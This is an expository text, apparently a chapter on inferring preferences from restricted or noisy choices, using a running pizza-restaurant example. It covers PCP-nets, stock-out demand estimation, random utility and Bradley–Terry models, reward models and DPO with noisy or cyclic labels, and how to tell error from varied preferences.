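In the previous section's example, 30% of customers want pepperoni, everyone who leaves it off wants mushrooms, and 40% of those who have neither would want peppers. Leaving olives aside, the probability that a customer's favourite is a pizza with only peppers is 0.7 × 0 × 0.4 = 0. If the mushrooms run out, the probability that it is their favourite of the remaining pizzas is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28.

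To estimate a rule from many orders, multiply their probabilities together. Suppose that X was free in a + b orders with parent values u, and that a of those customers chose x while b chose x′. If p is the probability of preferring x, these choices contribute pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ to the product, which is largest when p = a/(a + b). The best estimate is therefore

p(u : x ≻ x′) ≈ (orders with u and x in which X was free) / (orders with u in which X was free).

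Orders under different restrictions can all go into the same ratio. The only change to the online update is to skip any feature that the restriction fixed. Both versions assume that the restrictions are unrelated to the tastes of the customers who face them.

### What a shortage can reveal

Restricted orders can fill gaps that ordinary orders leave. The example, for instance, has no line about peppers on a pizza with neither pepperoni nor mushrooms. If the mushrooms run out for a hundred orders, about 70 of those customers will have neither topping, and the missing probability could be estimated from their orders with a standard error of about 0.06.

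Shortages can't fill every gap in the data, because they only take toppings away. Just 3% of customers want both pepperoni and mushrooms, and running out of another topping wouldn't produce more pizzas with both. To get more of them, the restaurant would need a special offer that put both toppings on every pizza.

Restrictions can also reveal the direction of an arrow. In the example, the preference about mushrooms depends on the pepperoni, but a PCP-net with this arrow reversed predicts the same unrestricted orders. If an offer puts mushrooms on every pizza, the original PCP-net still predicts pepperoni on 30% of them, while the reversed one predicts it on 4.1%. If three of the next ten orders have pepperoni, that result is about 43 times as likely under the original PCP-net as under the reversed one.

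A mushroom shortage would show even faster which PCP-net is right. The reversed PCP-net predicts that everyone will want pepperoni during the shortage, so a single order without it contradicts the model. If the original PCP-net is right, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the first three orders will leave out pepperoni. One order could be a mistake, so a cautious restaurant would wait for a few more.

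A mushroom shortage alone can't rule out the third explanation from the previous section, that customers have fixed tastes and neither preference depends on the other. A pepperoni shortage would distinguish this explanation from the original PCP-net, because everyone would then want mushrooms under the PCP-net, but only 73% would if tastes are fixed.

These shortages work like experiments because they remove a topping regardless of who wanted it. The restaurant can then see what the same mix of customers does without that topping.

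### Does a shortage leave the other probabilities alone?

Bigot and colleagues assume that a restriction doesn't change users' preferences, and conclude that the probabilities of the remaining rules don't change. But the shares estimated from orders can change even when nobody's preferences do.

Suppose half the customers want only pepperoni, but would have mushrooms if there were no pepperoni. The other half always want a plain pizza. When everything is in stock, only the customers who want a plain pizza leave off the pepperoni, so 0% of pizzas without pepperoni have mushrooms. That rises to 50% when the pepperoni runs out, because the other customers switch to mushrooms.

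The PCP-net has only one rule for mushrooms on a pizza without pepperoni, and no single probability fits both ordinary days and shortages. The model assumes its rules are independent, but the people who want mushrooms on a pizza without pepperoni are exactly the people who want pepperoni when it is available. With 60 unrestricted orders and 40 during a shortage, 20 of the 70 pizzas without pepperoni have mushrooms. The resulting estimate of 29% is too high for ordinary days and too low for shortages.

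To plan what to buy for the next pepperoni shortage, the restaurant should use the 50% figure. Pepperoni is the only topping that affects whether a customer wants mushrooms, so every order during a shortage shows whether that customer wants mushrooms when there is no pepperoni. The share of those orders with mushrooms is therefore the share of customers with that preference, whether or not their tastes are independent. Ordinary orders reveal this preference only for customers who chose to leave off the pepperoni.

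Comparing the two shares therefore tests the model. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the learner should keep the data separate or use a model that allows tastes to be correlated. The olives example allows a similar test because it gives two ways to estimate the same probability.

A difference can also have more ordinary causes. Pepperoni may run out mainly on Friday nights, when more families come in. Some people who wanted it may go elsewhere. If half of them leave during the shortage, only 25 of the remaining 75 customers, or 33%, will order mushrooms.

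### Restrictions that customers set themselves

Online shops often let customers filter the menu. If a customer ticks "no pepperoni", the record can look the same as one made when the pepperoni had run out. But the filter is usually evidence that the customer doesn't want pepperoni, while the shortage is no evidence either way.

Treating shortages as free choices made the estimate too low, but the opposite mistake makes it too high. Suppose that 80 of 100 customers want pepperoni, as before, but everything is in stock. If the other 20 all use the filter and the learner treats it as a shortage, it will ignore their choices about pepperoni. It will then see pepperoni on all 80 remaining pizzas and estimate that 100% of customers want it. If only 10 of the 20 use the filter, the estimate will be 80/90, or 89%.

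Filters also affect what the learner infers about the other toppings. In the example where customers would order mushrooms as a substitute, only those who want a plain pizza would filter out pepperoni. None of the filtered orders would include mushrooms, while half of the orders during a shortage would.

Siler's records don't show who set the restriction, though most websites could easily record this. If a customer set a filter to express what they want, their order is still their favorite of all the pizzas, and the learner can treat the choice as unrestricted. If they set it because of a vegetarian guest, the filter reflects the occasion rather than their own taste, and the learner would need information about the guest.

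A restriction that a user sets can't bias a model of someone else's preferences. Boutilier and colleagues describe a system for displaying medical records, in which a doctor's CP-net determines how to present each scan and note. When a viewer enlarges part of a scan, the system treats this as a restriction and rearranges the rest of the display to suit the doctor's preferences. The viewer's click gives no information about those preferences.

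### Menus that don't fix a feature

Even a complete record of the available options may not fit Siler's format. Laing gives two kinds of restriction that the format can't express. One rules out a single value of a feature that has more than two values, and the other requires at least one of two features to have a certain value.

The method extends easily to the first kind. Suppose a restaurant offers thin, thick and stuffed crusts, and the stuffed crust runs out. The forward sweep still works if it chooses the best remaining crust. A customer who takes the thin crust must prefer thin to thick, but might have ranked stuffed first, second or last. The probability of the choice is therefore the total probability of the three rankings that put thin above thick.

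A restriction that links two features is harder to handle. If a kitchen allows at most one topping, a customer who would like both pepperoni and mushrooms must choose one, and their CP-net may not determine which they prefer. Boutilier and colleagues make the same point about any two independent features when the best combination is impossible. When the CP-net doesn't determine the choice, the PCP-net doesn't define a probability for what the customer orders.

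An order from a limited menu still provides some evidence. If the menu has plain pizza and pepperoni pizza but not pepperoni with mushrooms, a customer who chooses the best available pizza and orders pepperoni must prefer it to plain. They may have liked pepperoni with mushrooms even more. A learner can safely infer a rule from a swap pair if both pizzas were on the menu.

But counting these inferences would give biased estimates. Suppose half the customers want both toppings and the other half want neither. If the first half split evenly between pepperoni and mushrooms, a hundred orders will include 25 pepperoni pizzas, 25 mushroom and 50 plain. We can't tell from the mushroom orders whether those customers prefer pepperoni to plain. If we leave those orders out, we'd estimate that 25/75, or 33%, of customers prefer pepperoni to plain, when the true share is 50%.

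### Sales that hide what people wanted

Without a stock record, the restaurant can't correct even the simple pepperoni share. If 48% of orders have pepperoni, perhaps 80% of customers wanted it and it was available 60% of the time. Or 96% could have wanted it and it was available half the time, or 48% wanted it and it never ran out. The codes Gimenez and Mengin use describe a restriction that would explain each purchase, but they don't show whether the restriction was real.

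A good stock record can help in estimating retail demand. In *Estimating Primary Demand for Substitutable Products from Sales Transaction Data*, Vulcano, van Ryzin and Ratliff (2012) assume that the seller knows which products were available in each period, but not how many customers bought a substitute or left without buying anything. They aim to estimate primary demand, which is how many people would have bought each product if everything had been in stock.

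The model gives each product j a positive weight v_j and gives buying nothing a weight of 1. If the available products are S, a customer chooses j with probability

v_j / (1 + Σ v_i),

where the sum covers every product i in S. The method estimates the weights as follows:

1. Start with weights based on each product's total sales.
2. For each period, estimate how many buyers of the available products were getting their first choice.
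3. Estimate how many customers wanted each missing product.
4. Add up the first choices, use the totals to calculate new weights, and repeat until the estimates settle.

In one simulation, five products had true weights of 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.05. The more popular products were available for fewer of the 15 periods:

| Product | Periods available | Units sold | Estimated first choices | Expected first choices under the true weights |
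|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 50 | 208 | 224 |
| 2 | 6 | 72 | 166 | 157 |
| 3 | 9 | 64 | 81 | 90 |
| 4 | 12 | 64 | 48 | 45 |
| 5 | 15 | 26 | 11 | 11 |

The customers' favourite product ranked fourth by sales. The method recovered the correct order and came fairly close to the true numbers. It also showed that most sales of the least popular product were to people who wanted something else. When that product was the only one left, 31% of its buyers (1.05/3.35) were getting their first choice.

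A common shortcut is to assume that, when a product was unavailable, it would have sold its average from the periods when it was available. For product 4, this gives 64 × 15/12 = 80 first choices, far more than the expected 45, because it counts substitutes as first choices. Across the five products, the shortcut's typical error was 27 units, compared with 9 for the method of Vulcano and colleagues. A restaurant would make the same mistake if it corrected the demand for pepperoni but still counted every mushroom pizza sold during the shortage as a first choice.

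The simulated customers followed the model exactly, and the method used the seller's true market share. It needs this figure because the same sales could come from a small number of keen customers or a larger number of less interested ones. In another simulation, changing the assumed share by 10% or 20% made the weights less accurate but had little effect on the estimated first choices.

The model also assumes that customers who can't get their favourite product switch to the others in proportion to the weights. Vulcano and colleagues recognise that this is unrealistic for some products. For example, a traveller who can't get a seat at 7 a.m. is unlikely to see a 7 p.m. flight as an ordinary substitute. A PCP-net can instead give the probability that someone wants mushrooms when there is no pepperoni, although this requires its rules to be independent of each other.

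### When the stock record is incomplete or wrong

Many sellers check their stock only now and then. Suppose a restaurant has ten portions of pepperoni at noon and none at four o'clock, and sells 25 pizzas in between. If it kept only the totals, the number of customers who wanted pepperoni could be anything from 10 to 25. If it kept the orders in sequence, it could find the tenth pepperoni pizza and treat every later order as a choice made without pepperoni on offer.

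Conlon and Mortimer (2008), in *Demand Estimation Under Incomplete Product Availability*, used data from 54 vending machines that reported their stock every four hours. Their method, which allows for products that ran out between reports, produced significantly different estimates of demand and predicted significantly larger effects of stock-outs on profits. According to Vulcano and colleagues, the method becomes difficult to use when several products run out at once, because the number of quantities to estimate grows exponentially.

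Stock records may also be wrong. Vulcano and colleagues cite a study of a large American retailer in which 65% of 370,000 inventory records were inaccurate. If a product is recorded as in stock but isn't on the shelf, its lack of sales will look like a lack of interest. *Estimating Demand for Substitutable Products when Inventory Records are Unreliable* (Steeneck, Eng-Larsson and Jauffred, 2016) proposes estimating demand by modelling sales and stock together when staff check the records rarely and at irregular times.

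These methods replace missing data with assumptions about how people arrive, choose and substitute. They can reduce the bias from shortages, but a seller who records which options were available at the time of each order needs fewer assumptions.

### Options that people never noticed

An accurate stock record doesn't show which options a customer considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright packaging catches their eye, without noticing a cheaper packet that contains more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two packets will infer that the shopper prefers bright packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

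The robot tries to infer a reward function, a numerical measure of how much the person values each possible result. It assumes people choose an option with probability proportional to e^(βr), where r is the option's reward and β measures how reliably they choose the better one.

Suppose β is 1 and the robot thinks it equally likely that the bright packet is worth 1 more or 1 less to the shopper than the cheap one. If the robot thinks the shopper considered both packets, one purchase of the bright packet makes it 73% confident that the shopper values that packet more. Ten such purchases raise the odds to about 22,000 to 1. But if the shopper noticed only the bright packet each time, they would have bought it whichever packet they valued more, and the robot should still be at 50%.

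Freedman and colleagues tested what happens when a robot is wrong about which routes a person could choose from, using four simulated grids containing lava and a goal. A simulated person showed the robot the best route from a limited set, and the robot inferred how much the person cared about lava and route length. Regret is the reward the robot lost by assuming the wrong set of routes instead of the right one, so negative regret means the mistake helped.

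| Routes the robot thought the person had | Did the person have the best route? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the wrong set often made no difference to what the robot did. The high mean in the last row depends heavily on one of the 24 cases, whose regret of 24.7 was half the total.

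That row can include extreme errors because the person's choice may be the worst of all the routes the robot assumes were available. In one example, the person could choose only between two poor routes and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed that shorter routes with less lava had also been available, so it inferred that the person wanted a long route with plenty of lava, when they wanted the opposite.

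Freedman and colleagues also proved that errors can cancel out. The average regret is zero if the person would choose the same option from either set, and if the robot is as likely to mistake the first set for the second as the second for the first. Errors wouldn't cancel out for a shop that ignores its shortages, because it always makes the same mistake of assuming too many options were available.

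When a pizza shop runs out of ingredients, the harm from assuming a full menu depends on whether the customer's favourite was still available. If their favourite is pepperoni and peppers and they order it on a day without mushrooms, the assumption does no harm. They would have ordered the same pizza anyway, so the learner correctly infers that they prefer it to the pizzas with mushrooms. But if their favourite was unavailable, the learner will wrongly infer that they rejected it.

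Freedman and colleagues suggest that it may be safer to assume too many options than too few, mainly because this makes the errors in the last row less likely. But in another of their experiments, assuming too many led to a large error. The person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot thought the person had also rejected a route that avoided the lava entirely. The robot's regret was 0.67, nearly three times the average across cases where it assumed too many routes and the person lacked the best one.

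Assuming too many options is also harder to detect than assuming too few. If a customer orders a pizza that isn't in the learner's record of the menu, the record must be wrong. But if the record includes a pizza that wasn't available, the customer's failure to order it looks like an ordinary preference. Freedman and colleagues propose that a robot could look for implausible choices and ask the person which options they had. For example, if a regular customer leaves off the pepperoni for the first time, the robot could ask whether they knew they could have it.

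## How do random utility models treat inconsistent choices?

Freedman and colleagues' robot used a model in which people choose an option with probability proportional to e^(βr). That formula comes from random utility models, the main numerical alternative to CP-nets. A random utility model gives each option a number, its utility, and adds a random term to it each time the person chooses. The person takes the option with the highest total. A customer who usually prefers pepperoni to mushrooms will therefore sometimes order mushrooms, which is consistent with the model.

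### A value plus a random term

The customer chooses option j if its utility u_j plus its random term ε_j is higher than the total for any other option on the menu. How often that happens depends on the distribution of the random terms.

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a normal, or Gaussian, distribution. If the terms are independent and have standard deviation s, then

P(x over y) = Φ((u_x − u_y) / (√2 · s)),

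where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For larger menus there is no such simple formula.

The Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail on the right, gives a simple formula for a menu M of any size:

P(j from M) = e^(βu_j) / Σ e^(βu_i),

where the sum covers every option i in M. A larger β means smaller random terms. Duncan Luce arrived at this rule in 1959, and machine-learning researchers know it as softmax. With only two options it becomes the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

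P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u_x − u_y))).

If pepperoni's utility is 1 higher than that of mushrooms, the customer chooses pepperoni 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3.

Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, cite Yellott's theorem that if the random terms in the utilities are independent and identically distributed, only a Gumbel distribution leads to Luce's rule. For pairs of options, the choice of distribution hardly matters. With suitable scaling, the Thurstone and Bradley–Terry probabilities never differ by more than one percentage point.

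Fitting the model means finding the utilities that make the recorded choices most probable. With β set to 1, seven choices for peppers and three against give a utility gap of ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85, while 99 for and one against give ln(99) ≈ 4.6. A CP-net would contain the same rule in both cases. One more choice against peppers would lower the first gap to 0.56, but peppers would still have the higher utility.

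In random utility models, unanimous choices cause more trouble than conflicting ones. If a customer chooses peppers ten times out of ten, a larger utility gap between peppers and the alternative always fits the data better, so the gap has no finite estimate. The usual remedy is a prior distribution that makes very large gaps unlikely.

### Why scale and noise cannot be separated

The formulas contain β and the utilities only as a product. A utility gap of 1 with β at 3 and a gap of 3 with β at 1 both give a 95% probability of choosing the better option, and no number of choices can distinguish the two cases. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) makes the same point about simulated raters, for whom doubling the noise is equivalent to halving every difference in value. Either change lowers 90% accuracy to 75%. Adding the same amount to every utility also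 leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

Researchers therefore fix one utility at 0 and β at 1. This doesn't affect predictions of the same customer's next choice under the same conditions, but it limits what we can conclude from the estimated utilities. Suppose Ann chooses pepperoni over mushrooms 95% of the time and Bob does so 73% of the time. Ann may like pepperoni more than Bob does, or she may just choose more carefully. To conclude that her preference is stronger, we have to assume that their choices are equally noisy.

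### What happens when the menu changes

The menu enters Luce's rule through the sum in the denominator, so a missing option just drops out. With β at 1, three pizzas might have these shares:

| Pizza | Utility | Full menu | No pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pepperoni | 2 | 67% | not available |
| Mushrooms | 1 | 24% | 73% |
| Plain | 0 | 9% | 27% |

A learner that has the menu for each order can combine both kinds of day in one estimate. The demand model of Vulcano and colleagues does this, with weights equal to e^(u_j) and a utility of 0 for buying nothing.

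The odds of mushrooms against plain are e to 1 in both columns of the table. Under Luce's rule, the odds between two options never depend on what else is on the menu. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The property fails when some options are close substitutes. Suppose half of a restaurant's customers choose pepperoni pizza and half choose mushroom, and the restaurant adds a second pepperoni pizza that differs only in being cut into squares. Customers who want pepperoni will probably split between the two versions, leaving mushroom at 50%. Luce's rule instead predicts that each of the three pizzas will get a third of sales, so mushroom's share would fall from 50% to about 33%.

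The error comes from giving the two pepperoni pizzas independent random terms. If they shared one term, a customer in the mood for pepperoni would like both versions more, and customers would still choose the mushroom pizza half the time. Multinomial probit models allow this by using correlated Gaussian terms, but a program usually has to estimate the choice probabilities by simulation.

### Two places to put the randomness

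A PCP-net draws the customer's preference rules at random, and the customer then chooses the best pizza under those rules. One rule covers many pizzas, so a customer who stops liking mushrooms stops liking them on every pizza the rule covers. Luce's rule instead draws a separate random term for each pizza, even for nearly identical pizzas.

This can lead to very different predictions from the same sales. In the earlier two-topping PCP-net, 38% of customers liked mushrooms best, 30% both toppings, 30% pepperoni and 2% plain. Luce's rule can match all four shares by giving each pizza its own utility. But if the mushrooms run out, Luce's rule keeps the odds of pepperoni against plain at 30 to 2 and predicts that 94% of customers will order pepperoni, while the PCP-net still predicts 60%.

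Luce's rule makes no assumption about features, so with twenty toppings it would need a separate utility for each of more than a million combinations. Most applications instead add up a value for each topping. This takes only twenty numbers, but then whether the customer wants mushrooms can't depend on whether the pizza has pepperoni. Including a value for every pair of toppings allows this, and takes another 190 numbers.

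Utilities can express trade-offs, such as when two minor toppings together matter more than a major one. They can also represent a diner who matches wine to food, whose preferences fit no acyclic CP-net. The model only has to assign the two matched meals higher utilities than the mismatched ones.

The two models also make different questions easy to answer:

| Question | PCP-net | Luce's rule |
|---|---|---|
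| How likely is the customer to prefer one given pizza to another? | Hard in general, and the two may be incomparable | One subtraction and the formula |
| How likely is a given pizza to be the favourite of all? | One multiplication per topping | A sum over all pizzas, unless topping values simply add up |
| What will the customer choose from a short, arbitrary menu? | Sometimes undefined | A sum over the menu |

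A shop that shows customers four products at a time would find Luce's rule more convenient, while a PCP-net suits a website where customers configure a product feature by feature.

### Learning a utility function from few comparisons

When options have numerical features, a learner can assume that similar options have similar utilities. A Gaussian process expresses this assumption as a probability distribution over utility functions, in which the utilities of any finite set of options are jointly normal. A kernel function determines how strongly the utilities of two options are correlated. The learner updates the distribution after each comparison, and the distribution's spread measures the learner's uncertainty.

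Benavoli and Azzimonti illustrate the method with Alice, a simulated person who compares room temperatures between 10 and 25 degrees. After 19 comparisons, none involving 18 degrees, the model leaves it uncertain whether she prefers 20 degrees to 18. After 40, it gives a probability close to 1 that she prefers 20, although she has never compared the two directly.

Benavoli and Azzimonti's simplest model requires the utilities to agree with every answer, so it fails on contradictory answers, as exact learning does. They describe several ways to relax this requirement.

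One is Luce's idea of a just noticeable difference. Alice states a preference for x over y only if

u(x) > u(y) + δ,

and otherwise reports no difference. She might notice no difference between 18 and 19 degrees or between 19 and 20, and still prefer 20 to 18. With δ at 0.025, two of her 19 comparisons, 15 against 19 degrees and 19 against 21, end without a preference.

If Alice has to answer anyway, she will sometimes pick the worse temperature. The model then sets the probability that she chooses x to Φ((u(x) − u(y))/σ), so mistakes are common only when the utilities are close. In the simulation with σ at 0.05, she made two mistakes, on the same two pairs.

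Both versions treat each answer separately. But a draught by the window could affect every answer about one temperature, so the tutorial also includes a model with one random term per option, shared across comparisons. Benavoli and Azzimonti used this model to generate 80 comparisons of 16 temperatures. A learner that assumed fresh noise for each answer fitted the noise as if it were preference and underestimated the uncertainty in the result, because the 80 answers contained only 16 random draws. A restaurant could have the same problem if it surveyed a customer at length on one unusual day.

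An ordinary classifier can also be trained to predict which of two options wins, without modelling utilities. On 130 simulated comparisons of temperature and humidity, a Gaussian-process preference model predicted 95% of new answers correctly, compared with 86% for a standard Gaussian-process classifier and 85% for a small neural network. The classifiers also got wrong 6% of the answers that followed from two others by transitivity. The simulated answers were based on a utility function, which favoured the model that assumed one. For preferences that really are cyclic, the tutorial gives a kernel that doesn't impose transitivity, but Benavoli and Azzimonti think modelling the causes of apparent irrationality is usually more informative.

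### Learning a distribution over objectives

Like a PCP-net, a numerical model can also assume that each choice is optimal and that the person's aims vary. Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger (2026), in *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning*, apply this to drivers who choose their own routes. Each driver attaches a cost to every road segment and takes the cheapest route that the network allows. The costs differ between drivers and depend on features of the roads. The learner knows the network and the features, but sees only the share of trips that used each segment. It works as follows:

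1. A neural network uses the features to predict a distribution of costs for each segment.
2. The program draws many sets of costs from this distribution and finds the cheapest route for each set.
3. It compares how often the simulated routes use each segment with the observed shares.
4. It adjusts the neural network to reduce the difference, then repeats the process.

The route problem includes the restrictions, so the learner treats each trip as the best route those restrictions allow. The scale of the costs is still undetermined, since multiplying every cost by ten changes no route. In the experiments, the method recovered the parameters of the true distribution only up to such rescaling.

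The experiments simulated drivers on grid-shaped road networks. A dispatcher used the learned distribution to assign drivers to riders while limiting the worst outcomes. The main measure, "post-decision surprise", was the squared difference between the expected cost under the learned distribution and the true expected cost. It was 2.4 to 114 times lower than for a dispatcher who knew the drivers' true average costs but ignored the variation, and 1.6 to 25 times lower than for the leading methods that allow for risk.

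Because the measure squares the error, a 25-fold reduction means the error is about five times smaller. Much of the other methods' surprise also came from drivers arriving early, and the drivers they sent rarely arrived late. Some of these methods did worse with more data, which Hudson and colleagues suspect was partly due to how they generated the road costs. They haven't tested their method on real drivers, who may not always take the route with the lowest cost for them.

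### Training language models on comparisons

The most prominent current use of the Bradley–Terry model is in training chatbots. The standard procedure has three steps:

1. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one.
2. A neural network called a reward model learns to score answers. Its training minimises −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w and r_l are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).
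3. The language model learns to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does not train a separate reward model. It uses the same Bradley–Terry formula, but scores an answer based on how much more likely the language model is to give it than before this training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the Bradley–Terry step is the binary logit model economists use for choices, and that neither procedure determines whose preferences should count when raters differ.

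The two answers each rater chose between are usually known, because the record contains both. It is less certain whether the Bradley–Terry model describes how raters choose. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that fitting the model amounts to finding the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, with more weight on pairs that occur more often in the data.

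If the model is wrong, the fitted utilities depend on which pairs people compared. For example, the customer with three moods chooses pepperoni over mushrooms, mushrooms over plain, and plain over pepperoni, each two-thirds of the time. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the fitted utilities are equal and every prediction is 50%. If the data include no comparisons between pepperoni and plain, the fitted utility gap is ln 2 for each of the other two pairs. These gaps add up to 2 ln 2, so the model predicts that the customer will choose pepperoni over plain 80% of the time, when the true rate is 33%.

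Pukdee and colleagues also show that the model fits exactly if, given the prompt, the preferred and rejected answers come independently from two separate sources. Developers can meet this condition by generating good and bad answers with different systems, but ordinary human comparisons may not meet it.

### How much do wrong labels matter?

Suppose that a fraction η of the labels is reversed at random. If raters would choose an answer with probability p, the data will show it winning with probability

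(1 − η)p + η(1 − p).

If 20% of labels are reversed, a better answer that would have won 95% of comparisons wins 77%, and one that would have won 73% wins 64%. Reversals narrow the gap between the better and worse answers, but the better answer still wins more often as long as η, the fraction of labels reversed, is below half.

Errors that follow a pattern are worse. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports tests of DPO on a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, using a public set of comparisons from Anthropic. The experimenters reversed some labels at random or according to the length of the answers, and measured how often the trained model ranked pairs correctly:

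| Labels reversed | At random | Depending on length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

Reversing 10% of labels based on length did more damage than reversing 40% at random, probably because random errors partly cancel, while errors linked to length teach the model a false rule about length. Dr. DPO, a variant designed to resist noise, scored 62.1% with 10% length-based errors but only 44.9% with 40%. The paper's own method, GAPO, did better at the lower rates but scored 52.0% at the 40% rate, the same as plain DPO.

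Noise that follows the Bradley–Terry model is milder because it mainly affects pairs whose items are similar in quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes an experiment in which such noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The scaling trend had the same shape as with clean labels but fit the data slightly less closely, although the theory behind it requires more comparisons when labels are noisy.

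One remedy is to train with an objective that allows for a given share of reversed labels. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives such an objective and cites noise rates of 20% to 40% in real datasets. Ordinary training reacts most strongly to labels that contradict a confident prediction. If the model scores the rejected answer 3 points higher, the gradient on that gap has a size of 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1. With an assumed error rate of 20%, the corrected objective reduces this to 0.12.

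Nobody knows the true error rate, so Wang and colleagues treat it as a setting to tune. They prove that setting it too high does no harm, but they assume that every pair has one right answer. If error-free raters divide 70 to 30, an assumed error rate of 20% makes the fitted split 83 to 17, which exaggerates the majority's preference.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) instead estimates a weight for each comparison. The learner trusts a label with weight 1, ignores one with weight 0.5, and reverses one with weight 0. The paper also proves a limit on how well a learner can tell whether a single label is correct or reversed. If both are equally likely beforehand, the learner will be wrong with probability at least 1/(1 + e^|d|), even if it knows the true gap d between the answers. This minimum is 27% for a gap of 1 and 5% for a gap of 3.

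The method can therefore reliably correct only obvious errors, but these may be the ones that matter most. Luo and colleagues reversed 10% to 30% of the labels used to train a language model with the method. The model's win rate did not fall as more labels were reversed. It was also higher than that of a model trained with ordinary DPO on the original labels, possibly because those labels already contained mistakes.

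### Cycles and proposed replacements

No reward model can represent a cycle, since the scores would have to satisfy r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A. A group can produce a cycle even if each member is consistent, as three raters would if each had one of the customer's three moods. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can represent a group's majority preferences exactly when they contain no cycle. They also prove that if three or more raters draw their rankings at random from the Luce model, the chance of at least one cycle quickly approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. The second result concerns large sets of answers, though, and doesn't show how often cycles occur among the few answers that raters typically compare.

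Their preferred alternative is Google DeepMind's Nash learning from human feedback. It directly estimates the probability that one answer beats another, without scoring each answer, and trains a language model whose answers no rival model can beat more than half the time on average. If no single answer beats all the others, the solution is a mixture of answers, which can preserve some minority preferences. Reward-based training, by contrast, tends to settle on one answer unless it is constrained.

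Measured cycle rates come mostly from AI judges, which developers often use in place of human raters. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5, all older models, and *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports 10.8% for a small Llama 3 model. These figures are weak evidence against Bradley–Terry, because that model also produces cycles. If three answers have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, β is 1 and judgements are independent, it produces a cycle in about 13% of cases. Cycles in pooled answers can also come from a mixture of consistent orderings, as *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues for language models' own choices.

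Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, keep the Bradley–Terry score and add a second term for cycles. Each answer has a score r and a list of numbers v, and the log-odds that y beats y′ are

r(y) − r(y′) + c(v, v′),

where c changes sign when the answers swap places. This lets A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, while a high enough score still allows a fourth answer to beat all three. On artificial data with exactly this structure, the model learned faster and more accurately than an earlier one that used only the cyclic term.

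On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, the gains were small. For a model based on Gemma-2B, accuracy rose from 55.9% with Bradley–Terry to 57.6%, and for one based on Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 70.1% to 71.0%. Some of the improvement may be due to tuning. When Huang and colleagues removed one of their design constraints from a larger version of the Llama model, it scored 71.3%, higher than either complete version.

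## Can choice data tell error from varied preferences?

A random utility model can fit inconsistent choices without explaining them. Suppose an account on a music service has picked rock 70 times and country 30 times. At least three explanations fit:

- One listener always wants rock and picks the wrong genre 30% of the time.
- One listener wants rock in some moods and country in others.
- Two people share the account, and the rock fan makes 70% of the picks.

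If the picks are independent, each explanation gives every pick a 70% chance of being rock. The probability of the whole record is then 0.7^70 × 0.3^30 in all three cases, so the record gives no reason to favour any of them, and neither would a thousand more picks in the same proportion.

The best policy depends on which explanation is true. If the country picks were mistakes, the service should always recommend rock. If they came from a mood, it should find out the mood first. If they came from a second person, it should set up a second profile. Checking recommendations against the next pick wouldn't show which policy is best, because "always rock" matches 70% of picks under all three explanations.

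### What other data could show

The order of picks can be evidence against slips. If slips happen at random, two successive picks agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. If two people take turns, each picking ten songs in a row, at least 90 of the 99 successive pairs agree. But moods also last for a while, so we can't tell from long runs of country whether there is one moody listener or two steady ones.

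Repeated questions can separate all three, provided that someone knows who is answering. If moods outlast a minute and have changed unpredictably a few weeks later, the answers should change at these rates:

| Same person asked again | Slips | Moods | Two listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minute later | 42% | almost never | never |
| Weeks later | 42% | 42% | never |

Correlations across features also help. If most of the country picks are live recordings and few of the rock picks are, a change of mood or listener is a more likely cause than separate mistakes. Context, such as the device or the time of day, can be just as informative. None of these signs is conclusive, because a single mistake, such as opening the wrong playlist, can change several features at once, and tired people may make more mistakes at night.

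*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) used repeated questions to study changing moral judgements. More than 400 people decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions of 60 comparisons. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. If these rates were constant, 11% to 32% of answers would differ between any two occasions.

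They also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. A person's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Random slips at a constant rate should not cause this decline, so it suggests that some people changed how they decided. Some participants came to rely on fewer of the patients' features, while others seemed to vary at random.

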